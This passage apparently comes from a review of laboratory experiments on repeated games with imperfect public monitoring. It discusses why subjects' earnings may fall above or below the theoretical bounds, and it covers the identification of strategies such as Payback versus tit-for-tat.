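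All subjects could chat with their partner for two minutes before each game, and almost all used the chat to coordinate. This probably raised cooperation in both treatments and may have limited how much the better signal could help.

### Limits of the comparison

The theory gives an upper limit on what players can earn in equilibrium. Mutual defection in every round is also an equilibrium in all these games, so earnings below the limit never contradict the theory. Similarly, lower earnings with better information do not contradict Kandori's theorem that better public signals never shrink the set of equilibrium payoffs, because subjects may be playing a worse equilibrium.

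Earnings above the limit are more informative, but they have several possible causes. Subjects may care about their partners' earnings, make mistakes, or use an asymmetric or private strategy that the symmetric formula does not cover. Aoyagi and Fréchette point out that mistakes could explain both of the gaps they found between earnings and the limit. Occasional mistakes set off punishments and lower earnings when players mostly cooperate in the best equilibrium. When players mostly defect in it, mistakes produce some accidental cooperation, which raises earnings. Fudenberg and colleagues tested for generosity by having subjects divide money with strangers after the games. How much subjects gave away did not predict whether they cooperated in the treatments with cooperative equilibria.

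Subjects' strategies may also not form an equilibrium. In each of Fudenberg and colleagues' treatments with an error rate of 1/8 and a benefit of 8 or less, no single strategy accounted for more than about 30% of subjects. At that error rate and a benefit of 8, an estimated 23% always defected. This earned far less than conditional cooperation, but subjects who hardly ever cooperate cannot learn that cooperating would earn them more.

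Researchers infer strategies from a limited number of choices, so different strategies may fit the same data. In *It's Payback Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues reanalysed Fudenberg and colleagues' data and included a strategy called Payback. It resembles tit-for-tat (copying the partner's last action) but can be an equilibrium. Payback accounted for most of the behaviour that the original analysis had attributed to tit-for-tat.

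The most efficient punishments are also hard to learn in a short session. At a benefit of 8 and an error rate of 1/8, subjects played about eleven games of eight rounds each. Even if everyone had always chosen to cooperate, a subject would have seen only one or two double defections, the outcome that triggers punishment.
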